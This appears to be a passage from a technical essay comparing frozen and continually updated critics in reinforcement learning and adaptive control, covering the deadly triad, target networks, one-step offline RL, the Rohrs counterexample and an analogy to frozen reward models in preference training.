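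The same problem arose in reinforcement learning long before language models. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning the value of actions, updates each estimate toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. If ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 too high on average. The update for the previous state then uses this inflated estimate in its target. If every update added the same bias, the total would build up to about 150 at $\gamma=0.99$.

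Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning, from 2010, reduces this bias by training two critics on separate data. One critic picks the action it rates highest, and the other estimates that action's value. An action that the first critic overrates by chance gets no such advantage from the second. However, the method can underestimate values instead.

A developer can use the same idea to check a frozen reward model by scoring the winning responses with a second reward model trained on different comparisons. With 1,000 equally good responses, the second score would be about average, and the apparent gain of 3.2 would disappear. But this works only to the extent that the two models make independent mistakes. If both overrate long answers, a long winning response will score too high on both.

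## When updating the critic diverges and freezing it is safer

Further training can correct errors that a frozen critic would keep, but with value functions it can also destabilize learning. Some update rules make the critic's errors grow without limit, and others make the actor cycle through policies without converging. Practitioners often hold part of a value function fixed for this reason, and in some experiments a critic fitted once and then frozen led to better policies than one that researchers kept updating.

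### A critic that moves its own target

In temporal-difference learning, the target for one state includes the critic's own prediction for the next state. This is called bootstrapping, and it makes the target depend on the same weights that training is changing.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-state example from 1997 to show how updating a critic can go wrong. State 1 leads to state 2, and every reward is zero, so the correct value of both states is zero. The critic has a single weight $w$ and predicts $w$ for state 1 and $2w$ for state 2, so it is exactly right when $w=0$.

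Suppose training updates the prediction for state 1 only. The target is a reward of 0 plus $\gamma\cdot 2w$, so with step size $\alpha$ the update is

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(0+2\gamma w-w)=\big[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big]\,w.$$

When $\gamma$ is above one half, the factor in brackets is greater than 1. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ it is 1.098, and $w$ grows about 11,500-fold in 100 steps. If $w$ starts at 1, the first prediction is 1 and its target is 1.98. One step raises the prediction to 1.098 but also the target to 2.17, so the gap widens.

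The growth requires three conditions. The first is function approximation, meaning that states share weights. If the critic stored a separate number for each state, updating state 1 would not change the value of state 2, and the prediction would reach its target and stop. The second is bootstrapping. If the target were the actual return, which is zero, $w$ would shrink by 10% per step.

The last ingredient is off-policy data, meaning training data that don't match the behavior of the policy the critic is evaluating. Suppose state 2 repeats with probability 0.9 and otherwise the run ends. The policy then visits state 2 ten times, on average, for each visit to state 1. An update in state 1 changes $w$ by $+0.98\alpha w$, and an update in state 2 changes it by $-0.436\alpha w$ on average. At the policy's ten-to-one ratio, the state 2 updates outweigh the state 1 updates and $w$ goes to zero.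 If training updates the two states equally often, $w$ still diverges.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad. The best-known example is from Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995). The version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, has seven states and two actions. One action always leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the remaining six at random. The critic evaluates a policy that always takes the first action, using data from a policy that mostly takes the second. All rewards are again zero. The critic's weights go to infinity, even though it has eight weights for seven states and could represent the right answer exactly. According to *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015), Baird's counterexamples cover both plain value prediction and Q-learning, and the average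 update is itself unstable, so sampling noise isn't the cause.

*Reinforcement Learning* attributes divergence to the lack of a fixed objective. Ordinary regression reduces an error measured against fixed targets, and small enough steps can't make that error explode. Bootstrapping lacks this guarantee, but it doesn't always diverge. Gordon proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that for two popular algorithms, the weights may oscillate forever but must stay within a bounded region.

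### How often it happens with neural networks

These examples are tiny and contrived. Deep Q-learning learned to play Atari games even though, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it combines all three ingredients. To test how harmful the deadly triad is in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. The team called any estimate above that limit soft divergence.

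Standard Q-learning diverged in this sense in 61% of its runs. Estimates often exceeded a million, but they usually fell back below 100, and no run became unbounded. Less bootstrapping made divergence much rarer. Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs when targets used one real reward before switching to a prediction, compared with 21% when they used ten. Making the data more off-policy raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Bigger networks were slightly less stable, although the team had expected them to be more stable.

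Agents with unrealistic value estimates tended to play worse. Some Q-learning agents with estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, probably because the critic overrated all the actions by similar amounts and kept them in roughly the right order. So the theoretical worst case looks rare with deep networks, but large temporary errors are common and usually hurt performance.

### Freezing the target for a while

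The standard defense is a target network, a second copy of the critic whose predictions are used to compute the main critic's training targets. The main critic is updated at every step, while the copy stays fixed except when the main critic's weights are copied into it at intervals (every 2,500 steps in the Atari experiments). *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) points out that the targets are fixed between these refreshes, so the main critic's task becomes least-squares regression.

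In the Atari runs, the two versions of Q-learning that took their target values from a frozen copy were the most stable. But in the two-state example, freezing the copy for a while only slows the divergence. Starting from $w=1$, with the same settings as before, the weight grows as follows.

| Copy refreshed | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 11,500 | $4\times10^{40}$ |
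| Every 10 steps | 139 | $3\times10^{21}$ |
| Every 100 steps | 1.98 | 926 |
| Never | 1.98 | 1.98 |

With a copy that never changes, the critic can't diverge, but it can't reach zero either. It settles at a wrong answer because the copy was wrong.

Temporarily freezing a copy of the critic can sometimes make training converge instead of only delaying divergence. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) treats everything between two refreshes as one large update to the copy and analyses whether such updates bring it closer to a solution. The paper proves convergence under mild conditions, with constant step sizes and a well-chosen refresh interval, even for nonlinear critics and off-policy data. The proof may require changing the method by adding a penalty on the weights. In the two-state example, no interval is enough without such a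 change, because even a perfect fit to the frozen targets multiplies the weight by 1.98. The 2021 paper also changes the method, by adding two projections that pull the weights back into a permitted range.

Fellows and colleagues also find that target networks stop helping if step sizes shrink to zero, as the classic convergence theorems require. A method that diverges without a target network then still diverges when one is added.

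### Policies that go in circles

The actor can also fail to settle on a policy even when the critic evaluates each one without diverging. Bertsekas (2010) gives an example of this with approximate policy iteration in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*. The version below uses rewards instead of costs, sets $\gamma=0.9$, and simplifies the example by assuming that staying always succeeds.

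In state 1, the actor can stay for a reward of 1 or move to state 2 for a reward of 0. State 2 leads back to state 1, also with a reward of 0. Staying in state 1 forever has a value of 10, and moving back and forth between the states has a value of 0. The critic again predicts $w$ for state 1 and $2w$ for state 2.

1. Suppose the current policy is to stay. It only ever visits state 1, so the critic fits that state exactly and sets $w=10$. This also makes it predict 20 for state 2, whose true value under this policy is 9.
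2. The actor compares staying, which scores $1+0.9\times10=10$, with going, which scores $0.9\times20=18$. It switches to going.
3. The new policy earns nothing, so the critic sets $w=0$, which is exactly right in both states.
4. Staying now scores 1 and going scores 0. The actor switches back, and the cycle starts again.

The procedure alternates between the best policy and the worst. More generally, each setting of the weights makes some policy the best-scoring one, so the weights divide into regions, one for each policy. Evaluating a policy produces one setting of the weights. If that setting lies in the policy's own region, the procedure stops. Otherwise, the actor switches to the policy whose region contains it. Because there are finitely many policies, a procedure that never stops must eventually repeat itself.

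Smaller updates make the problem harder to see. In the example, the actor stays when $w$ is below 1.11 and goes when it is above. Gradual training therefore pushes $w$ up toward 10 when it is below 1.11 and down toward 0 when it is above. If the steps shrink over time, $w$ converges to 1.11, which would look like success on a training curve even though 1.11 isn't the value of state 1 under either policy. Bertsekas says in his 2011 survey that after such a run, one has to test the many policies it produced and pick the best.

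Some critics avoid cycling. For example, if the critic sorts states into fixed groups and gives each group one value, the policies provably stop changing. This convergence also removes one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the policy-iteration bound. However, the choice of features is much more limited.

### The Tetris record

Tetris suggested that such problems might matter outside toy examples. Most researchers who used the game as a test gave their programs the same 22 features of the board, and the task was to find good weights for them. In Bertsekas (2011), in *Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming*, a set of lecture slides, the record up to then looks like this:

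| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Approximate policy iteration | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| Policy gradient | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| Approximate linear programming | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| Random search over weights | 600,000 to 900,000 |

Random search tries out sets of weights, plays games with each, and then tries more sets like those that scored well. Its success shows that the 22 features were good enough for strong play, so the other methods, which used the same features, fell short because they didn't find the right weights.

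In his 2010 paper, Bertsekas blames oscillation between poor policies. In his survey, he leaves the cause open and names the difficulty of the game and the whole approach of approximating values as other candidates. Oscillation also doesn't fully explain the policy gradient result, because that method doesn't jump from one best-scoring policy to the next, though Bertsekas suspects that it gets stuck in a similar way. These results also don't show that a frozen critic would have done better. Random search won by measuring the true score directly thousands of times, which is easy in Tetris but expensive when the score comes from people.

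### One improvement step, then stop

A more direct test of freezing comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy has to learn from a fixed set of recorded behavior. Most offline methods alternate between updating a critic and improving the actor. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) instead tested training a critic to evaluate only the policy that collected the data, then training the actor against that frozen critic.

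They compared three designs:

- **One-step.** Train the critic to convergence on the data-collecting policy, freeze it, and train the actor for 100,000 gradient steps.
- **Multi-step.** Split the same 100,000 actor steps into five rounds, and retrain the critic after each round to evaluate the new policy.
- **Iterative.** Alternate throughout, with two critic updates for each actor update.

All three used the same recorded data and started from the same critic. A penalty on KL divergence kept the actor near the data-collecting policy, and the team tuned its strength separately for each design. The tasks involved three simulated robots from a standard benchmark, D4RL, in which a score of 100 is about expert level. Averaged over the robots, the results were:

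| Data came from | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half-trained policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| A half-trained policy and an expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random actions | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

The team also tried two other ways of improving the actor. On 16 benchmark datasets, the best of the one-step methods beat the best published iterative result on ten and tied on one, though a few wins were tiny. One-step training was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Performance in iterative runs often rose for a while and then collapsed unless the penalty was strong, and under a strong penalty all the designs performed about equally well. However, the team chose the penalty by testing policies in the simulator, which someone with only recorded data couldn't do.

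Goo and Niekum (2021) independently reached a similar result in *You Only Evaluate Once*. Their method also evaluates the data-collecting policy once, and adds a rule that keeps scores low for unfamiliar actions. It was competitive with iterative methods on part of the same benchmark. They point out that the first critic is safe from the deadly triad because it evaluates a policy on that policy's own data. The data become off-policy only when the actor changes and the critic has to evaluate the new policy from the old data.

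### Why more rounds made things worse

Brandfonbrener and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that a policy is harder to evaluate the further it is from the data. They took policies from various points in training and fitted a new critic to each, using a separate dataset collected by the original data-collecting policy. The critics' errors increased with the policy's KL divergence from that original policy.

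The second is that the errors in successive critics are related. Each round reuses the same data and starts from the previous critic, so a state that the first critic overrates is likely to stay overrated. If the error that the data leave in each state and action were a fixed amount $\varepsilon(s,a)$, every critic in the sequence would be exactly right about the wrong reward:

$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

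Repeated rounds of policy iteration then find the policy with the highest total, as intended, but part of that total is error. The errors are largest where data are scarce, so each round can move the actor further from the data and add more error to the total. In the team's experiments, the critics used in training came to overestimate the policies' values. Critics trained from scratch on independent data also became less accurate, but without the same upward bias.

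A small grid world illustrates this. One corner gives a reward of 1, and actions taken along two of the walls give an average reward of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. In a limited sample, a few bad squares look good by chance. After the first improvement step, the policy mostly heads for the corner. Later steps spread the overestimated values of those bad squares across the grid, and performance often drops.

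The one-step design did better in tests where no method could collect new data to check its critic's estimates. These results don't count against updating a critic with fresh data, since new rewards would correct the overestimates.

### When repeated updates win

The random-action datasets reversed the ranking on two of the three robots. The designs that kept updating averaged 11.4 and 10.4 there, against 6.9 for one-step. Random data cover a wide range of actions, so the critic can evaluate new policies more reliably. They are also a poor starting point, because an action's value when followed by random actions is a poor predictor of its value under a competent policy.

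The team confirmed both parts of this explanation in the grid world. They replaced the data-collecting policy, which sometimes headed for the good corner, with one that sometimes headed away from it. The new data contained many more visits to the noisy squares, so the estimates there were more accurate, and fewer visits to the corner, so the first critic carried less information about how to get there. Multi-step training now did far better than one-step training. But when the team mixed random robot data with data from the half-trained policy, a surprisingly small share of the latter was enough to put one-step training ahead. They suggest repeated updates for large datasets with broad coverage and a single step when the data come from a fairly good policy with a narrower range of behavior, though they have no theorem for where the boundary lies.

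### What one greedy step can cost

A single step does come with a guarantee. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that collected the data and $\pi_1$ the new policy, and write $Q^{\pi_0}(s,\pi_1)$ for the average of $Q^{\pi_0}(s,a)$ over the actions $\pi_1$ takes in state $s$. The performance-difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, says that from any starting state $s_0$,

$$V^{\pi_1}(s_0)-V^{\pi_0}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[Q^{\pi_0}(s,\pi_1)-V^{\pi_0}(s)\big],$$

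where $d$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi_1$ spends in each state. To see why, imagine following $\pi_1$ for the first $n$ steps and $\pi_0$ from then on. Raising $n$ by one changes the expected return by $\gamma^n$ times the bracketed difference, averaged over the states reached at that point. Adding up all these changes turns $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$.

Now suppose a critic $\hat Q$ is within $\delta$ of $Q^{\pi_0}$ everywhere, and $\pi_1$ always takes the action that $\hat Q$ scores highest. In every state,

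$$Q^{\pi_0}(s,\pi_1)\;\ge\;\hat Q(s,\pi_1)-\delta\;\ge\;\hat Q(s,\pi_0)-\delta\;\ge\;V^{\pi_0}(s)-2\delta.$$

The bracket in the lemma is therefore at least $-2\delta$, so the new policy's value is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ lower than the old one's. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that is 20 points on a scale of 100. The new policy is certain to be better if the critic scores $\pi_1$'s actions above $\pi_0$'s by more than $2\delta$, averaged over the states $\pi_1$ visits. This result compares the new policy with the starting policy, whereas the policy-iteration bounds concern the distance from the best possible policy.

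A second greedy step against the same critic changes nothing, because the actor already takes the highest-scoring action in every state. An actor that moves gradually keeps changing, but the argument doesn't show that each step improves on the last. Showing that would require a critic that estimates the current policy's value, but this one still estimates the value of $\pi_0$.

A two-choice task shows the difference, even with a perfect critic and no discounting. The actor first either stops and receives 0.5 or continues to a second choice, between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. The original policy continues half the time and then picks the better reward 40% of the time, so it earns 0.45 on average. Under its exact value function, stopping is worth 0.5 and continuing is worth 0.4.

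Suppose the actor corrects its second choice first, which is likely because the gap between the scores is ten times larger there. It now earns 0.75. But the frozen critic still gives continuing a value of 0.4, which was correct only for the old policy. Further training therefore teaches the actor to stop every time, and its earnings fall to 0.5, which is still above the original 0.45, as the guarantee requires. If the critic had been refitted when the actor was earning 0.75, it would have given continuing a value of 1, and the actor would have gone on to earn 1.

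### What carries over to a reward model

A frozen reward model can't diverge, since its weights don't change. Retraining it wouldn't set off the deadly triad either, because its targets are recorded human choices instead of its own predictions, so each refit reduces a fixed error on a fixed set of comparisons. Training it on labels from an earlier version of itself would be closer to bootstrapping. The risk of divergence is therefore the main technical reason to freeze a value function, but gives developers little reason to freeze a reward model. However, the offline results suggest that refitting a reward model on the original comparisons is likely to reproduce the original errors.

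RLHF resembles the one-step design in that the actor trains against a single frozen critic under a KL penalty. But the critic in the one-step experiments estimated the returns of a particular policy and was trained on the true rewards in the data. A reward model isn't the value function of any policy. It scores a finished response, and when a task takes many actions, the score for one action doesn't account for what follows. An actor could choose the highest-scoring action at every step and still end up in a bad state, and the one-step guarantee wouldn't apply.

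If the whole response counts as a single action, its value is its true reward under every policy. The argument then applies with the reward model as the critic, and the loss relative to the base policy is at most $2\delta$. This bound has the same weakness as the earlier one for a single choice, because $\delta$ has to cover even responses that nobody has compared.

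## Adaptive control: a model is good only for some controllers

Engineers who control machines face a similar problem. They design a controller using a model of the machine fitted to data recorded while an earlier controller was running. The new controller may drive the machine into conditions that the data don't cover.

Adaptive control deals with this problem by automatically adjusting a controller in real time when the behavior of the system it controls is unknown or changing (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, *Adaptive Control*, 2011). Engineers call that system the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a furnace or a robot arm. An adaptive controller estimates how the plant behaves while steering the plant's output toward its target.

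The usual way to combine estimation and optimization is certainty equivalence, which means choosing the action that would be best if the current estimate were exactly true. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, point out that this ignores the effect each has on the other. An actor that maximizes a frozen reward model also treats an estimate as the truth, but that estimate is no longer updated.

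### Two plants that look alike until the gain rises

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews adaptive methods that turned out to have hidden defects. One of his examples starts with a model in which the output $y$ follows the input $u$ according to $dy/dt=u-y$. After a sudden change in the input, the output covers 63% of the distance to its new level in one second. Engineers write this model as $1/(s+1)$, where $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time. The real plant has an extra lag of a tenth of a second:

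$$\frac{1}{(s+1)(0.1s+1)}.$$

Without feedback, the outputs of the model and the real system never differ by more than 0.08 when the input jumps from 0 to 1. A feedback controller sets $u=K(r-y)$, where $r$ is the target and the gain $K$ determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error. At a gain of 1, the outputs still stay within 0.07 of each other. At a gain of 100, the model predicts that the output will settle smoothly within a few hundredths of a second, but the real output overshoots its final level by about 58% and then oscillates.

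Under feedback, the real plant has the characteristic equation $s^2+11s+10(1+K)=0$. At $K=100$ the damping ratio is $\zeta=0.17$, so the overshoot is $e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\approx0.58$.

A further lag of a hundredth of a second, $1/(0.01s+1)$, makes the mismatch dangerous. The model still predicts stability at every positive gain. The real plant now obeys

$$0.001s^3+0.111s^2+1.11s+(1+K)=0.$$

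A cubic with positive coefficients is stable exactly when the product of its two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here the condition is $0.111\times1.11>0.001\,(1+K)$, so the plant is unstable at any gain $K$ above about 122.

The model's error matters only for fast changes. At a gain of 1 the loop takes about half a second to respond, so a lag of a tenth of a second makes little difference. At a gain of 100 the model predicts a response in about a hundredth of a second. The real plant can't respond that quickly, so each correction takes effect late and pushes the output past the target.

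Conversely, plants that behave very differently without feedback can behave almost identically with it. Without feedback, the output of $1/(s+1)$ settles and that of $1/(s-1)$ grows without bound, but under a feedback gain of 100 the two outputs stay within about 2% of each other. A model that is very poor for one controller can therefore be excellent for another, which is why Anderson says that a fitted model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers.

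### Adapting as fast as the plant responds

The MIT rule, from the late 1950s, was one of the first recipes for adaptive control. Suppose the designer knows a plant's lags but not the constant $k$ that multiplies its output. The controller multiplies the target $r$ by an adjustable number $\theta$, and a reference model with the same lags produces the desired output $y_m$. The rule lowers the squared error by moving $\theta$ downhill:

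$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-g\,(y-y_m)\,y_m.$$

The designer chooses the adaptation speed $g$. If the target is a constant $R$ and the plant has the two lags from Anderson's first example, the loop's characteristic equation is $0.1s^3+1.1s^2+s+G=0$, where $G=gkR^2$. The loop is stable only when $G$ is below 11. If $gk=1$, a target of 3 gives $G=9$ and $\theta$ converges, but a target of 4 gives $G=16$ and $\theta$ oscillates with growing amplitude. Tests that use only small targets would therefore miss the instability.

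This happens because the rule adjusts $\theta$ as if the current error came from the current $\theta$, when the output is still responding to earlier values. The mismatch does little harm while $\theta$ changes much more slowly than the plant responds. As $G$ approaches 11, the adaptation becomes about as fast as the plant's faster lag, and the rule starts correcting errors that it has already corrected. The actor-critic theorems use timescale separation to avoid a similar problem.

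### A quiet loop produces too little information

Slow adaptation can still fail if the data contain too little information. A good controller holds the plant near its target, so the signals barely move, small disturbances dominate them, and the estimates drift. Once the estimates drift far enough, the controller built on them lets the plant swing widely. These swings contain plenty of information, so the estimates recover and the plant becomes quiet again until the next episode, a cycle engineers call bursting.

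Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that it can affect a wide class of estimators. Let the measured output be $y=w^\top\theta^*+d$, where $w$ is a list of measured signals, $\theta^*$ the true parameters and $d$ a small disturbance. The standard requirement for learning $\theta^*$ is persistent excitation. For some window length $T$ and some positive $c$, the signals must satisfy

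$$\int_t^{t+T}w(\tau)\,w(\tau)^\top d\tau\;\ge\;c\,I\qquad\text{for all } t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In other words, in every window the signals must vary enough in every direction that any error in the parameters would affect the output. When there are disturbances, $c$ also has to be large enough for this effect to stand out.

Tsakalis's construction can be illustrated with one parameter. Suppose the true parameter is 1 and the signal is only 0.01. A disturbance of 0.05 raises the output from 0.01 to 0.06, so the data fit a parameter of 6 perfectly, and the estimator converges to 6 with no remaining error. If the signal then jumps to 1, the estimator predicts 6, but the plant's own response is 1. A disturbance a hundred times smaller produces the same burst if the initial signal is also a hundred times smaller. In the worst case, the size of the burst depends on how wide a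 range of parameters the designer considers possible, and hardly at all on the disturbance.

Average performance can hide this problem. According to Tsakalis, many modified algorithms keep all signals bounded and the root-mean-square error small, yet still suffer short, repeated bursts. Some of these algorithms ignore errors below a chosen threshold, which helps if the plant is constant but does not protect against bursts if the plant changes while the signals are quiet.

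In a similar case, McKinney and colleagues blamed their relearners' failures on narrow preference data. The data were narrow because a sampler that ran well produced few clips of bad running.

### The Rohrs counterexample

By about 1980, several research groups had proved that their adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, which for the plants above is simply the number of lags. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that every physical system has fast behavior that its model leaves out, and that none is free from disturbances. They tested a standard algorithm on the plant

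$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The designer's model includes only the first factor. The second factor adds fast, heavily damped behavior. The controller sets $u=k_r r+k_y y$ and adjusts both gains to make the plant behave like $3/(s+3)$. If the model were exact, $k_r=1.5$ and $k_y=-1$ would achieve this. The real plant is stable for any constant $k_y$ between about −17 and 0.5, and the simulations started with $k_y$ at −0.65.

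| Target | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3+1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| $0.3+2\sin 8t$ | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable within about 70 seconds |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | slow drift, then unstable within about 560 seconds |
| 0 | constant 3 | slow drift, then unstable within about 1,120 seconds |

At 16.1 radians per second, the modeled and neglected parts of the plant together delay its response by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error instead of opposing it. The modeled part alone could never delay it by more than a quarter of a cycle. The slow drift has another cause. The controller changes each gain at a rate proportional to the output error times the signal that the gain multiplies. A disturbance puts the same sine wave into both, and when the two waves are in step their product is

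$$a\sin\omega t\cdot c\sin\omega t=\tfrac12ac\,(1-\cos2\omega t).$$

The average of this product is $\tfrac12ac$, not zero, so the gain keeps moving in one direction while the output seems to have settled. Both $a$ and $c$ are proportional to the disturbance, so halving the disturbance makes the drift about four times slower but doesn't stop it.

In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström blamed the constant target, which provides enough information to determine only one parameter while the controller adjusts two. For this plant, the steady output equals the target whenever $k_r=0.5-k_y$. The pairs $(1.5,-1)$ and $(10.5,-10)$ therefore work equally well on a constant target, and nothing stops a disturbance from pushing the gains along this line until the plant becomes unstable near $k_y=-17$. A slow, strong oscillation in the target would determine both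 gains. If the designer can't add one, Åström suggests monitoring the excitation and turning adaptation off when it is poor, to avoid fitting a model to bad data.

Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms and places it among the failures that have an explanation and a remedy. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded in an earlier report that existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods unless someone fixed these problems. In the published paper, which has the same title, they softened this verdict and accepted such algorithms where a known stable backup controller or another safety net can guarantee stability.

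All of these runs would have stayed stable if the gains had been frozen at their starting values, so updating on uninformative data was worse here than not updating. Refitting a reward model on near-identical responses could be similarly risky, because the labels would be mostly noise.

### Critics in control engineering

Adding a critic to an adaptive controller doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, Werbos (1998) explains that a critic is attractive because it can estimate the long-run effects of an error, while ordinary adaptive control often minimizes the next tracking error. A critic with exactly the right weights would guarantee stability for any plant that a controller can stabilize, but those weights are difficult to find.

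Werbos finds that no established way of training a critic has what he calls quadratic unconditional stability, even for linear plants without noise. Roughly, this means that a quadratic measure of the error in the critic's weights never grows, whatever data arrive. Temporal-difference learning lacks this property, as the two-state example showed when its weight grew without limit. Some variants have it, but with noise they almost always converge to the wrong weights. Werbos proposes new designs to avoid both problems.

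He also describes an approach that had worked better in practice, in which engineers train a controller offline on a wide range of plant conditions and freeze its weights before use. In aerospace, freezing the weights before flight can also make government approval easier to get. The controller can still adjust to a changing plant because its feedback loops keep measuring the output and estimating what has changed. A frozen reward model, by contrast, gets no measurements of the true reward while the actor trains.

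### Wrong estimates that nothing tests

A stable loop can also settle on a wrong estimate, which Keskin and Zeevi call incomplete learning. In their main example, a decision-maker chooses a number $x$ and observes $y=\theta x+\text{noise}$. The true $\theta$ is 2.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. After each observation, the decision-maker estimates $\theta$ by least squares and sets the next $x$ to the estimate minus 1.

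If the estimate is ever exactly 1, the next $x$ is 0. The observation is then pure noise, the estimate doesn't change, and the next $x$ is 0 again. An estimate close to 1 also slows learning sharply. Each observation adds $x^2$ to the total information, so an estimate of 1.1 adds 0.01 per round, while the correct estimate would add 2.25. In 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 rounds, about 20% of the estimates converged to 1, and they were still there when the runs were extended to 30,000 rounds.

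Keskin and Zeevi prove that this happens with positive probability for any true $\theta$ other than the uninformative value. The estimate converges to the truth exactly when the total information grows without limit. The failure can still occur if $\theta$ fluctuates between fixed limits on one side of the uninformative value. Enough deliberate experiments prevent it, and so does adaptively limiting how much past data the estimator uses. If the decision-maker has no uninformative action, plain certainty equivalence is enough.

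For a critic, this problem makes underestimates harder to detect than overestimates. New labels on the actor's outputs would reveal an overestimate. But if the critic gives the "good" response in the three-response example a score of −1, the actor stops producing it, and later labels contain no evidence that the score was wrong.

### Certifying each change of controller

Anderson and Gevers (1998), in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, name three basic difficulties. Models are almost never exact, the designer of a controller for an unknown plant can't know whether the goal is achievable, and signals may become extremely large before the controller converges. As a remedy, they limit each change of controller using a metric that Glenn Vinnicombe developed.

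Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson (2003), in *Safe adaptive controller changes based on reference model adjustments*, set out the mathematics. For two constant gains, the distance is

$$\kappa(K_0,K_1)=\frac{|K_1-K_0|}{\sqrt{(1+K_0^2)(1+K_1^2)}}.$$

The loop formed by plant $P$ and gain $K_0$ also has a stability margin $\rho$ at each frequency. The margin lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 0 at the edge of instability. If the new gain is closer to the old one than this margin at every frequency, the new loop is stable, and its margin is at least $\rho-\kappa$. (Controllers that vary with frequency have to meet one further condition, which positive constant gains always meet.)

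The designer doesn't know the real plant's margin, but can compute the model's margin $\rho_0$ and measure how far the real loop differs from the modeled one. Let $\varepsilon$ be a limit on this mismatch, as a fraction of $\rho_0$, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the margin that the designer is willing to lose. The condition

$$\kappa(K_0,K_1)\le(\alpha-\varepsilon)\,\rho_0$$

then guarantees that the real plant keeps a margin of at least $(1-\alpha)\rho_0$.

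For the plant with three lags, starting from a gain of 1, the largest gain that the test certifies depends on what the designer knows:

| Basis for the decision | Largest certified gain |
|---|---|
| The model $1/(s+1)$, taken as exact | no limit |
| The model and the measured mismatch, keeping 30% of the margin | about 2 |
| The model and the measured mismatch, giving up the whole margin | about 4.5 |
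| The real plant's exact margin | about 17 |

The plant is stable up to 122, so the test is cautious, but it rules out the jump to very high gains that the model alone would permit. Once the new controller is running, the designer can measure the mismatch again and take another step. When the model allows no further progress toward the goal, Lecchini and colleagues fit a new one to data from the current loop.

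Anderson and others call a related method windsurfing. Kosut (2001) compares it to a beginner on a board, who reacts gently at first and then learns to react more sharply. The beginner falls while learning, and the moments just before a fall may show what to change next. In control design, the designer gradually widens the bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the loop follows its target.

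Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson (2004), in *The Windsurfer Approach to Iterative Control and Identification Using an H∞ Algorithm*, tested the approach on a simulated robot arm. They started with a bandwidth of 0.1 radians per second and raised it by 10% at a time, checking at each step that the design met its specifications and that the real and modeled loops still agreed. At 1.0 the mismatch reached 0.4698, slightly above its starting value of 0.4684, so they discarded the latest controller and fitted a new model. The second model lasted until 8.2 and the third until 11.2. After that, they could not meet the specifications at a wider bandwidth even with a new model, and the procedure stopped.

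That stop is useful because it shows the designer that this method may not reach the goal. An earlier windsurfer design for the same arm reached 12 radians per second, but the mismatch between its real and modeled loops was 2.15, compared with 0.26 for the new design.

Another approach switches among ready-made controllers. *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*, by Wang, Paul and colleagues, gives conditions under which switching can never cause instability if at least one candidate can stabilize the plant. Such guarantees may cover only the long run. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007) warn in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control* that such an algorithm can still temporarily connect a destabilizing controller.

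### How closely a reward model fits the comparison

Most parts of an adaptive control system have a counterpart in preference training.

| Adaptive control | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Plant | People's judgments of responses |
| Fitted model | Reward model |
| Controller | Actor |
| Data from the old controller | Comparisons of the base policy's responses |
| Raising the gain | Optimizing harder against the proxy reward |
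| Signals that barely move | Comparisons that cover few kinds of response |
| Fitting the model again after a step | Retraining the reward model on new responses |

The comparison fits Anderson's first lesson best. A reward model's accuracy on the base policy's responses is like a model's accuracy at a gain of 1, and optimizing the actor much harder is like raising the gain to 100.

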